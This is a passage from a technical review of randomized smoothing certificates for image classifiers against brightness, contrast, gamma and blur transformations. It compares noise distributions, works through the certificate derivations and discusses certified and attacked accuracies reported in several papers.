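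The possible draws fill a square with side a, and a shift moves this square. The share of the old square that the new one still covers is (1 − θ_S/a)(1 − θ_V/a). For a given sum θ_S + θ_V, this share is smallest when only one of the parameters changes, and then the loss is the sum divided by a. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure the size of a shift in the ℓ1 norm, which here is simply θ_S + θ_V, and use

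ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1).

With a = 12, the bound on the loss of accuracy grows by 8.3 percentage points for each unit of average shift. A shift of one unit in both parameters has size 2, so the bound is 16.7 points, slightly more than the exact 16.0.

Kumar and colleagues publish the certified accuracies for this transformation only as curves, for several combinations of training and smoothing noise. The formula implies that each curve is a straight line that starts at the accuracy on unshifted images and falls by 1/a per unit of average shift. They trained with parameters up to 8 and smoothed with parameters up to 12 for their comparison with ordinary networks. For small shifts, the certified accuracy across their three colour transformations stayed fairly close to the measured accuracy of the networks trained with noise.

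A larger a makes the line flatter but removes more of the picture. If brightness and saturation both have a mean of 0.4, then once either parameter exceeds 9.3, the division compresses all brightness differences into less than one grey level of an ordinary image file. With a = 12, this happens in 40% of draws. The hues remain, and a network that receives unrounded numbers might still detect the other differences. Standardising every image to a fixed mean and spread would remove such changes without any noise.

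### The same variance, two different losses

Both uniform and Gaussian noise can be used for a parameter that can be positive or negative, such as a constant b added to all pixel values. The table compares the largest loss of accuracy that the distributional certificate allows for one parameter when both distributions have standard deviation σ. The uniform distribution then has a width of 3.46σ.

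| Average shift | Loss with uniform noise | Loss with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 7.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5σ | 14.4 points | 19.7 points |
| 1σ | 28.9 points | 38.3 points |
| 2σ | 57.7 points | 68.3 points |
| 3σ | 86.6 points | 86.6 points |
| 3.46σ | 100 points | 91.7 points |

For small shifts, the loss grows at a rate of 0.289/σ with uniform noise and 0.399/σ with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise gives the better guarantee only beyond a shift of about 3σ, where even a perfect base classifier could guarantee no more than 13% accuracy. Uniform noise is therefore better wherever the certificate is useful, by up to 11 percentage points.

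For symmetric noise with a single peak or a flat top, the loss from a shift of d equals the probability that the noise lands within d/2 of its centre. A distribution with a high peak puts a lot of probability there. Uniform noise has the lowest peak of any distribution with the same variance, so for small shifts no other noise of equal variance loses less.

Gaussian noise has an advantage in per-input certificates when vote shares are high. This advantage does not carry over to the distributional certificate, because that certificate does not use the vote shares of individual images.

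The advantage of uniform noise shrinks when two parameters change at once. If both change equally and the combined shift has an ℓ2 norm of 1σ, the loss is 36.7 points with uniform noise on a square and 38.3 with Gaussian noise. Like the per-input comparison, all these figures assume that the base classifier is equally accurate under both kinds of noise.

### Brightness together with contrast

Li and colleagues certify single inputs against a joint change of brightness and contrast. They add a constant b to every pixel value and multiply the result by e^k, so x becomes e^k(x + b). Both parameters can be negative, and a positive k raises the contrast. Applying the change with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives

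e^k₂(e^k₁(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

The contrast parameters add up, but the brightness parameters do not, because the second one is divided by the first contrast factor. For example, a brightness change of 0.1 with a contrast factor of 1.2, followed by a brightness change of 0.06, is equivalent to a single change with b = 0.1 + 0.06/1.2 = 0.15, not the 0.16 that addition would give.

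This complicates the certificate. Suppose the smoothing draws the contrast parameter from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the brightness parameter from one with standard deviation τ, both centred on zero. An attack with (k, b) moves the centre of this noise to (k, b), but it also changes the spread of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)τ. When centre and spread change together, the worst-case region no longer has a simple shape, and Li and colleagues found the resulting expressions intractable. They get around this with an intermediate distribution that has the old centre and the new spread:

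1. Change only the spread (their Lemma 2). If k is positive, the brightness noise becomes narrower and extreme values become rarer. In the worst case, the base classifier gives label A exactly for the extreme values, and its vote share p drops to p̃ = 2(1 − Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))). If k is negative, the noise becomes wider. The worst case is then that label A wins only near the centre, and the share drops to p̃ = 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1.
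2. Move the centre (Lemma 3). The two distributions now have the same spread, so the usual Gaussian argument applies, with each parameter measured in its own standard deviations. Label A still wins if √((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

Take σ = τ = 0.3, a vote share of 95%, and an attack that adds 0.1 to the brightness and multiplies the contrast by 1.2, so k = ln 1.2 = 0.182. The first step lowers the share from 0.95 to 0.94, and Φ⁻¹(0.94) is 1.55. In the second step, the contrast change is 0.182/0.3 = 0.61 standard deviations and the brightness change is 0.1 × 1.2/0.3 = 0.40. The combined distance is 0.73, well below 1.55, so the label is safe and keeps at least about 80% of the votes.

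Lowering the contrast weakens the guarantee more. If the attack divides the contrast by 1.2, the first step reduces the vote share to 0.90, which lowers the limit from 1.55 to 1.27. The distance is 0.67, so the label is still safe, but by a smaller margin.

An attacker can choose any combination of brightness and contrast changes within a range, and there are too many to test individually. Li and colleagues therefore use the smaller of τ and e^(−k)τ as the spread in the second step. The distance then grows with the size of either parameter, and the limit falls as the contrast change gets larger in either direction, so it is enough to check the largest increase and the largest decrease in contrast, each with the largest brightness change. In the example, this stricter rule raises the second distance from 0.67 to 0.69, and both checks still succeed. Together they certify every contrast factor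 between 1/1.2 and 1.2, combined with any brightness change up to 0.1 in either direction.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 images from each dataset, so one image counts for 0.2 percentage points. They also attacked the classifiers, starting from 100 random parameter values per image. One attack drew these values evenly from the permitted range, another favoured the ends of the range, and a third improved each starting value step by step. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack.

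| Dataset and permitted change | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast ±40% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast ±40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

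Without an attack, the undefended networks reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet, so smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy by only about one or two points. This loss is much smaller than with pixel noise, probably because a brighter or darker picture still shows all its shapes.

For brightness alone, the certificates can hardly be improved. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by one image on CIFAR-10 and by two on ImageNet. With contrast added, the gap on ImageNet widens to seven points.

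The vote shares required for certification probably explain much of this gap. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both parameters. At that noise level, a brightness change of 0.4 requires a vote share of 84%. If the contrast may also rise or fall by a factor of 1.4, the two checks require 98%, and a factor of 1.5 requires 99.2%. When Li and colleagues extended the contrast range from 40% to 50%, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.4% to 45.0%, but accuracy under attack fell only from 68.4% to 67.6%. Extending the range by the same amount for brightness alone lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 points.

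The best noise level also differs between brightness and contrast. On ImageNet, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered certified accuracy for brightness changes from 70.2% to 67.6%. For contrast changes, the same increase raised certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0%, although accuracy without an attack fell by about four points. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained the network for combined brightness and contrast changes with a standard deviation of 0.4 and smoothed it with 0.6, because they found wider noise at test time helps against large changes.

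Earlier methods, which track the possible range of every value through the network, certified none of the CIFAR-10 images, even for joint changes of only 30%. Later smoothing methods have barely improved on earlier smoothing results. *GSmooth* (2022), which extends smoothing to transformations that are not resolvable, reports 82.5% for contrast on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.4% for Li and colleagues' method. *General Lipschitz* (2023) draws the contrast factor from a log-normal distribution, which is equivalent to drawing k from a Gaussian. It certified 69% of images for brightness changes of up to 0.4 and 62% with contrast added, compared with 68% and 62% for the best competing methods in its own comparison.

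### Clipped pixel values

All of this assumes that pixel values are unbounded. Image files limit their range, so software usually clips them, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Later changes can't restore the information lost to clipping. For example, a pixel at 0.9 that is brightened by 0.3 and then darkened by 0.3 ends at 0.7 instead of returning to 0.9. With clipping, brightness changes therefore no longer combine additively, and the proof fails.

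Li and colleagues leave clipping out of both their proof and their attacks. The classifier can also skip clipping for its own random copies, because a network accepts pixel values outside the normal range. But the attacked image usually arrives as an ordinary file, in which out-of-range values have been clipped. If the attack pushed no pixel out of range, the file contains exactly x + b, apart from rounding, and the certificate holds. Brightening a photograph with a white sky violates this condition, because the white pixels are already at the maximum value.

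The error from clipping can be large. If a tenth of the colour values in an ImageNet picture each lose 0.1, the ℓ2 norm of the error is about 12, far more than smoothing with pixel noise can certify. Rounding to 256 levels also prevents exact composition, but it changes each value by at most half a level, so the norm of the error is at most 0.76 for the same picture. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds the size of rounding and similar errors. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) proposes including such conversion errors in the attacks that a defence has to withstand.

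Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as additional parameters of the transformation. When an image is clipped at two upper limits in a row, only the lower one matters, so many different second limits give the same result. Their definition of a resolvable transformation excludes this, so the extension would need at least an adapted proof. Kumar and colleagues avoid clipping by dividing by the largest value, but their certificate then covers a different change from overexposure, which loses the detail in a photograph's bright areas. Their transformation compresses the whole range and keeps that detail.

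Protection against one kind of brightening may carry over poorly to another. Li and colleagues trained a smoothed model for combined blur, shifts in position, and changes in brightness and contrast, then tested it on the strongest brightness corruption in two public benchmarks. It scored 71.8% on the CIFAR-10 version and 35.8% on the ImageNet version, while undefended networks scored 82.4% and 56.8%. The severity of the corruption, which Li and colleagues suspect is too great even for people, does not by itself explain why the undefended networks scored higher. On CIFAR-10, both models lose about six points to the corruption, and the smoothed model scores lower because it was less accurate to begin with. On ImageNet, the smoothed model loses 26 points and the undefended one 18.

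Smoothing can also be done without a formula for the transformation. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) point out that certificates for particular transformations are easy to interpret but cover only changes chosen in advance. They find the 500 training images most similar to the input and draw Gaussian noise mainly in the directions in which these images differ. When classifying whether a face is smiling, they certified 92% of 100 images at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise. The comparison favours their method, because the network was not trained on noisy images and the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two schemes.

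Their guarantee also has a gap that fixed noise on brightness or contrast avoids. The proof assumes that the noise is still based on the original image after the attacker changes the input. But a deployed classifier receives only the altered image, which may have different nearest neighbours, and it would then draw different noise.

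## Gamma correction: symmetric and skewed noise

Gamma correction brightens or darkens a picture by raising every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25 with γ = 2 and 0.71 with γ = ½. Black and white don't change and all other values stay between them, so nothing needs clipping. Photo editors and medical imaging software use gamma correction to bring out detail.

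Two gamma corrections in a row amount to one:

(x^γ)^β = x^(γβ).

Gamma factors multiply rather than add, and the factor that changes nothing is 1, not 0. Changing the volume of a sound recording works the same way.

### Two ways to draw a random factor

Taking logarithms turns the product γβ into the sum ln γ + ln β, so one can draw ln β from a Gaussian, Laplace or uniform distribution centred on zero and use the certificate for additive transformations. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on the logarithm, the label is guaranteed not to change for any factor γ between e^(−sΦ⁻¹(p)) and e^(sΦ⁻¹(p)), where p is again the vote share. The two ends are reciprocals, so a certificate that covers doubling the exponent also covers halving it.

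Muravev and Petiushko, in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw the factor itself. They wanted a distribution that produces only positive numbers and concentrates them around 1, which rules out the exponential distribution because its density is highest at zero. They chose the Rayleigh distribution, which describes the length of an arrow whose two coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers. The probability of a factor below z is

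F(z) = 1 − exp(−z²/(2σ²)).

On a logarithmic scale, this noise is skewed, with a longer tail towards small factors. If σ is set so that half the factors lie below 1, then 5% lie below 0.27 and 5% lie above 2.08, and 0.27 is much further from 1 than 2.08 is on that scale.

### The Rayleigh interval

If an attacker applies a factor γ and the classifier then applies a random factor β, the base classifier receives the original image with the total factor γβ. The worst-region argument then gives the certificate in four steps:

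1. Suppose the attack darkens the image, so γ is above 1. The ratio of the new density to the old one at a total factor z is γ⁻² exp(z²(1 − γ⁻²)/(2σ²)), which grows with z.
2. The worst region therefore contains all factors below some cut-off c, with F(c) = p.
3. After the attack, the total factor falls below c only if β is below c/γ. The probability of this is F(c/γ) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/γ²).
4. Label A keeps its majority while this probability exceeds one half, which means while γ is below γ₂ = √(ln(1 − p)/ln ½).

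If the attack brightens the image, the ratio falls with z and the worst region contains all factors above a cut-off. Its probability drops from p to p^(1/γ²), and the label is safe while γ is above

γ₁ = √(ln p/ln ½).

With a vote share of 90%, the certificate covers all factors from 0.39 to 1.82.

Muravev and Petiushko also prove a version for several factors at once, which could cover a separate γ for each colour channel. The certified region then has no simple formula and must be computed numerically.

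### Noise without an adjustable width

Neither limit depends on the scale parameter σ. Increasing σ multiplies every random factor by the same constant, which has the same effect as applying one fixed gamma correction to all copies. On the logarithmic scale, this shifts the noise without widening it, so its standard deviation is always π/(2√6), or about 0.641.

The choice of σ still affects the vote shares because it determines where the noise is centred. On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko compared setting the median factor to 1 (σ = 0.85) with setting the mean factor to 1 (σ = 0.80). Setting the median to 1 gave better certificates, and they used it from then on.

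A user who expects only mild attacks would want narrower noise, and the paper ends by asking for a family of distributions that offers this choice. The Weibull distribution would do, although the paper does not consider it. Its distribution function is F(z) = 1 − exp(−(z/λ)^k), and the shape k = 2 gives the Rayleigh distribution. Repeating the four steps above with k in place of 2 yields

γ₁ = (ln p/ln ½)^(1/k) and γ₂ = (ln(1 − p)/ln ½)^(1/k).

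The scale λ cancels as before, but k remains and sets the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, which is 1.283/k. At a vote share of 90%, k = 4 certifies factors from 0.62 to 1.35, and k = 1 certifies 0.15 to 3.32. Setting k = 1 gives the exponential distribution, which Muravev and Petiushko rejected. Its peak at zero is less of a problem than it seems, because on the logarithmic scale the density peaks near the centre. Nobody seems to have tried these distributions on a network, so the effect of k on the vote shares is unknown.

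### Which attacks favour which shape

The table compares certified factors for distributions with the same standard deviation on the logarithmic scale as the Rayleigh noise, 0.641. Inverse Rayleigh noise is 1 divided by a Rayleigh factor.

| Noise | Vote share 90% | Vote share 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.12 to 2.58 |
| Gaussian on ln β | 0.44 to 2.27 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| Laplace on ln β | 0.48 to 2.07 | 0.17 to 5.89 |
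| Uniform on ln β | 0.41 to 2.43 | 0.34 to 2.97 |
| Inverse Rayleigh | 0.55 to 2.56 | 0.39 to 8.30 |

In all these cases, the upper limit is the p-quantile of the random factor divided by its median, and the lower limit is the (1 − p)-quantile divided by the median. A long tail on one side therefore extends the certificate on that side.

At a vote share of 90%, Rayleigh is the only noise distribution that certifies a brightening with γ = 0.4, which lifts mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.76. It is also the only one that fails to certify a darkening with γ = 2. It needs a vote share of 15/16 (93.75%) to certify γ = 2 but only 84% for γ = ½, while Gaussian noise needs 86% for either. Below a vote share of about 72%, the skew is no longer an advantage, and Gaussian noise certifies larger changes than Rayleigh noise in both directions.

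The advantage exists only for per-input certificates. The distributional certificate of Kumar and colleagues depends on the total variation between β and γβ. Dividing both by γ leaves the total variation unchanged, so the bound is the same for γ and 1/γ, however skewed the noise. A shift by a factor of 2 can lower accuracy by 47 percentage points with Rayleigh noise, 41 with Gaussian noise and 31 with uniform noise of the same width.

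### What the experiments found

Muravev and Petiushko trained several 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10, following the procedure of Li and colleagues. They certified 500 test images using 100,000 random copies of each, and tried several widths for the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Rayleigh noise did better than all of them for small factors, but not for large ones. Muravev and Petiushko published this comparison only as curves.

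Inverse Rayleigh noise does better for large factors, as expected, but its certificates for darkening are worse than the Rayleigh certificates for an equivalent brightening. Strong darkening makes different images look more alike than strong brightening does, so the network makes more mistakes. For example, mid-grey drops to 0.001, which is practically black, with γ = 10, but rises only to 0.93 with γ = 1/10. The formula for the interval can't show this effect because the vote share is one of its inputs.

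The paper's appendix gives certified accuracies for a few fixed ranges. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 81% for all factors from 0.154 to 2.44, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet reached 63% for factors from 0.100 to 2.68. Both results used 1,000 copies per image. The ImageNet range is the widest that 1,000 copies can justify at 99.9% confidence, so the network must have labelled every copy correctly for 63% of the images. The CIFAR-10 range allows about five wrong labels per image. Networks trained on gamma correction evidently handle it easily.

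Gamma correction is so easy to withstand that smoothing adds little robustness in practice, though it does provide a proof of robustness. Muravev and Petiushko also attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers by moving γ away from 1 in small steps until the label changed. The smoothed network withstood almost the same range of γ as an unsmoothed network trained on gamma-corrected images.

*General Lipschitz* later reported better results on ImageNet. Its method certified 66% of images for gamma factors from 1 to 2, compared with 54% for Muravev and Petiushko's method, and 66% for factors from 0.5 to 1, compared with 61%. The older method's weaker result for darkening fits the vote shares calculated above, 93.75% against 84%. The paper also lists Rayleigh noise for gamma correction, and the interval from γ₁ to γ₂ is already the widest that a vote share can guarantee with this noise, so a better proof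 cannot explain the gain. The gain more likely comes from the training or from how the noise was centred and scaled. The newer method also certified 62% of images when gamma factors from 0.8 to 1.4 were combined with contrast factors from 0.6 to 2.

### Rounding to 256 levels

All these results ignore rounding, which keeps gamma corrections from combining exactly, as it does with brightness changes. For example, a correction with γ = 2 turns the twelve darkest of the 256 levels black, and no later correction can separate them.

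Muravev and Petiushko call the setting without rounding idealized and the one with rounding realistic. In the realistic setting, they add a second layer of smoothing, a method from Fischer and colleagues. For each random gamma factor, the classifier adds Gaussian pixel noise to several copies of the image and takes a vote among its predictions for them. A rounding error smaller than this inner vote's certified radius cannot change the vote's result. An outer vote over the gamma factors then works as before.

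The inner vote needs a limit on the rounding error. On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko estimated that the ℓ2 norm of the error is below 0.18 in 90% of cases when the attacker's factor is between 0.86 and 1.15. For factors between 0.71 and 1.33, the limit is 0.22. They used pixel noise with σ = 0.25, so the inner vote has to reach 76% in the first case and 81% in the second. The other 10% of cases, together with the sampling errors, lower every outer vote share used in the certificate by about 11 percentage points.

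| Setting (CIFAR-10, 20-layer network) | Certified factors | Copies per image | Sampling confidence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized | 0.154 to 2.44 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 81% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 × 50 | 99.9% | 13% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 × 50 | 99% | 20% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 20 × 50 | 99.9% | 18% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 40 × 50 | 99% | 33% |

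In each product, the first number is the number of gamma factors and the second is the number of noisy copies per factor. Certified accuracy falls from 81% to a third or less, even for a far narrower range.

The loss comes partly from the pixel noise, which makes images harder to recognize, and partly from the small number of gamma factors. To certify factors from 0.71 to 1.33, the outer vote share must still be 71% after the deduction. If all 40 votes agree, the share is at least 84% at 99.9% confidence, which leaves 73% after the deduction. If one of the 40 votes goes to another label, only 68% is left and the image has no certificate. At 99% confidence, an image can still be certified with one such vote, which helps to explain the rise from 13% to 20%. More gamma factors would reduce this problem, but each additional one requires another 50 passes through the network.

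Pixel noise is the harder obstacle for larger pictures. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so errors of the same size per value have a norm seven times as large, roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Cohen and colleagues certified only 28% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5. Muravev and Petiushko did not test ImageNet with rounding.

They expect skewed noise to suit image scaling too, since shrinking an image destroys more detail than enlarging it. But the interpolation errors from scaling were too large for the second layer of smoothing to handle.

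### Tailored noise on pixels

Skewed noise is useful for gamma correction because a user may worry more about overexposure than darkness, or the reverse. An ℓ2 ball can't favor one direction because it contains every change together with its opposite, so the weaker side of an asymmetric certificate would determine the radius. Researchers have since tried to tailor the distribution of pixel noise in other ways.

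Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the square of the distance r from the centre in the Gaussian density, exp(−r²/(2σ²)), with other positive powers of r. This changes the shape considerably in one dimension but makes almost no difference to the certified radius for images, and their formula for the radius approaches that of Cohen and colleagues as the number of dimensions grows. The likely reason is that the exponent affects only the total length of the noise, while its direction remains uniformly random, and with thousands of colour values that length is nearly the same in every draw.

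A second family in the same paper did help, but only in a scheme that measures vote shares under two noise distributions instead of one, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. With that scheme, the best exponent raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4%. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) found that Gaussian noise usually gives the largest radius at a given vote share, with Laplace and Pareto noise of equal variance close behind. But in its experiments, an exponent below 2 gave a better balance between radius and accuracy.

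One could also mix noise of several strengths, so that some copies stay close to the original image. Rostermundt and Anderson, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, report clearly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at intermediate radii. But they define the mixture as a sum of independent Gaussians, which is a single wider Gaussian. Ten Gaussians with standard deviations spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.5 sum to one with σ = 1.21. Their theorem certifies a radius proportional to the largest standard deviation, 0.5, which is less than half the radius the standard formula gives for the same noise.

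Their experiments are hard to reconcile with that definition. With 100 components, the sum would have σ = 3.8, enough noise to obscure a CIFAR-10 image, yet the reported accuracy rises with the number of components. If the program instead picked one component at random for each copy, as a true mixture does, the theorem would not cover the results.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest reported gains. Here, "asymmetric" means that each pixel gets its own noise level and constant offset, not that the noise is skewed. The certificate divides the change to each pixel by that pixel's noise level, so the pixel with the least noise limits the ℓ2 radius. The offsets do not appear in the radius formula, but they can raise the vote share.

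Fixed patterns with less noise in the centre of the picture improved certified accuracy only slightly, and lowered it on CIFAR-10. Patterns learned for a whole dataset modestly improved the ℓ2 radius. Results improved much more when a network chose the noise levels and offsets for each image. At a radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 65%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

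That last result has the same gap as the nearest-neighbour method of Niazi and colleagues, because the proof relies on noise chosen for the clean image, which a deployed classifier may never receive. Hong and colleagues defend the design by saying that the certificate concerns the clean input and the noise depends only on that input. But this would allow the network that chooses the offsets to recognize the clean image and add a pattern that encodes its label. The vote would then be nearly unanimous at any noise level, so the certified radius could be very large, even though an attack that fooled this first network would change the answer. The trained networks may not have gone that far, but they did learn large offsets to compensate for strong noise, so the 65% should not count as protection against an attacker.

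Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, close the gap for a simpler kind of adaptation, in which each image gets its own σ. They prove that the usual radius remains valid if σ is the same for every image within that radius. To guarantee this, a second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, which gives the choice its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add.

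Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, this method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet the gains were between 8.6% and 17.1%. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Every image still receives ordinary Gaussian noise and only its strength varies, so the improvement does not come from an unusual distribution.

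## Gaussian blur: one-sided noise for a change that cannot be undone

Blur can only increase, unlike brightness, contrast and gamma, which can go up or down. The smoothing noise therefore has to protect against changes in only one direction, which favours different distributions from those used so far.

### Squared radii add

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, in pixels, is the blur radius. Li and colleagues use the squared radius as the parameter α, so α = 36 means a radius of 6 pixels.

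Blurring with squared radius α and then with squared radius β is the same as blurring once with squared radius α + β. For example, a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

To see why, think of a picture as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Gaussian blur leaves the stripes where they are and weakens their contrast. If a wave has ω cycles per pixel, the blur multiplies its contrast by

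exp(−2π²ω²α).

A second blur multiplies it by exp(−2π²ω²β), and the exponents add. This holds for every wave, so it holds for the whole picture.

At α = 36, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 64% of their contrast, those that repeat every 20 pixels keep 17%, and those that repeat every 10 pixels keep 0.08%. Restoring the 10-pixel stripes would mean amplifying them about 1,200 times, along with the rounding errors in the file. Sharpening filters strengthen fine detail, but a certificate for blur does not cover them because they are a different transformation.

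The attacker's α and the classifier's random α are therefore never negative. This rules out ordinary Gaussian noise on α, as it did for the brightness and saturation lifts. Li and colleagues consider three alternatives: uniform noise between 0 and some maximum, folded Gaussian noise (the absolute value of a Gaussian number), and exponential noise.

### The radius for exponential noise

Exponential noise with rate λ has the density λe^(−λz) for z ≥ 0. A draw exceeds z with probability e^(−λz), so weak blurs are common and strong ones rare. The mean and the standard deviation are both 1/λ. The certificate follows in four steps:

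1. The attacker blurs the image with α and the classifier adds a random blur ε. The total is α + ε, which is never below α.
2. Exponential noise has no memory. Among ordinary draws, those above α have exactly the same distribution as α + ε. The attack thus has the same effect as throwing away every draw below α and keeping the rest, which is a share e^(−λα) of all draws.
3. The base classifier fails to return label A on a share 1 − p of the ordinary draws. In the worst case all these failures occur at blurs above α, so none of them are thrown away. They then make up a share (1 − p)e^(λα) of the draws that remain.
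4. Label A keeps its majority while this share is below one half, which means while

α < ln(1/(2(1 − p)))/λ.

Suppose the noise has a mean of 10 and label A gets 98% of the votes. An attack with α = 10 can raise the share of failures from 2% to 5.4%, and one with α = 20 can raise it to 14.8%. The certificate ends at α = 32.2.

Laplace noise is exponential noise mirrored around zero. At the same λ, it certifies the same radius as exponential noise, but in both directions, and its variance is twice as large. The negative half adds variance without adding protection against an attacker who can only increase the parameter.

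### Radii at equal vote shares

The table gives the certified radius for one parameter when every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. For blur, the uniform noise ranges from 0 to 3.46. Gaussian and Laplace noise are included only for comparison.

| Noise | Vote share 60% | Vote share 90% | Vote share 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.22 | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Folded Gaussian | 0.28 | 1.61 | 3.15 |
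| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a vote share of about 82%, folded Gaussian noise from there to 90%, and exponential noise above that. The differences are small at low vote shares and large at high ones. The uniform radius cannot exceed 1.73 standard deviations. If 100,000 random copies all get the same label, exponential noise certifies 8.9 standard deviations at 99.9% confidence, compared with 3.8 for Gaussian noise.

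### When the vote share depends on the noise

Like the earlier comparisons, this table assumes that the vote share stays the same when the noise changes. That can hardly be true for blur, because distributions with equal variance blur the picture by different amounts. At a standard deviation of 10, the median draw is 6.9 for exponential noise, 11.2 for folded Gaussian noise and 17.3 for uniform noise.

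A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the base classifier recognizes an image at every blur below some level t and fails at every blur above it. The vote share is then the probability that a noise draw falls below t. For all the distributions in the table, the certified radius is t minus the median of the noise, if t lies within the noise's range. With t = 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the results are as follows.

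| Noise | Vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 86.5% | 13.1 |
| Folded Gaussian | 77.2% | 8.8 |
| Uniform | 57.7% | 2.7 |

In this model, exponential noise is the best of the three whenever any of them gives a certificate, because it has the lowest median. Uniform noise no longer has an advantage at low vote shares.

Li and colleagues also compared the three distributions on trained networks. For all three, they used a standard deviation of 10 on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels) and ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10, and they kept all other training and certification settings the same. Exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on all three datasets. They published the certified accuracies only as curves and did not rank the other two distributions in the text.

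This result supports the choice of exponential noise, but it doesn't test the assumption behind the table. Exponential noise both certifies more at a given high vote share and blurs the typical copy less, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Part of the outcome was also certain in advance: with a standard deviation of 10, uniform noise cannot certify any blur beyond α = 17.3, and certifying α = 36 requires a vote share of 99.6% with folded Gaussian noise but 98.6% with exponential noise.

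*GSmooth* compares the same three distributions for zoom blur, the streaks that appear when a lens zooms during the exposure. On average, uniform noise was better for small radii and exponential noise for large ones, though the effect differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This fits the table of equal vote shares better than it fits the simple model. But zoom blur is not resolvable, and the method has to add a second kind of noise, so the finding may not carry over to Gaussian blur.

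### Certified accuracy

For their main results, Li and colleagues used exponential noise with a mean of 10 on MNIST and ImageNet and a mean of 5 on CIFAR-10. Each attacked accuracy is again the lowest across their attacks.

| Dataset and permitted blur | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, α up to 36 | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
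| CIFAR-10, α up to 16 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, α up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

Smoothing with random blur lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, compared with the undefended networks. Brightness noise lowers it by only one or two points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because, unlike blur, it doesn't erase shapes.

Certified accuracy is within about two points of accuracy under attack on every dataset. This may be because real networks are close to the worst case in the derivation, a classifier that fails only at blurs stronger than the attacker's. A network trained on blurred images probably fails mostly on the blurriest ones. For pixel noise, the worst case is a linear classifier, which real networks resemble much less.

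The mean of the noise matters more for blur than the noise level did for brightness:

| Mean of the noise | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified to α = 16 | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, certified to α = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 57.4% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

The zero looks like a sampling limit rather than a failure of the network. With a mean of 5, certifying α = 36 requires a vote share of 99.96%, which 90.4% of MNIST images reached. The 100,000 copies that Li and colleagues say they used are enough to establish that share, but with 10,000 copies even a unanimous vote would certify only α = 33. The ImageNet test may have used fewer copies than stated.

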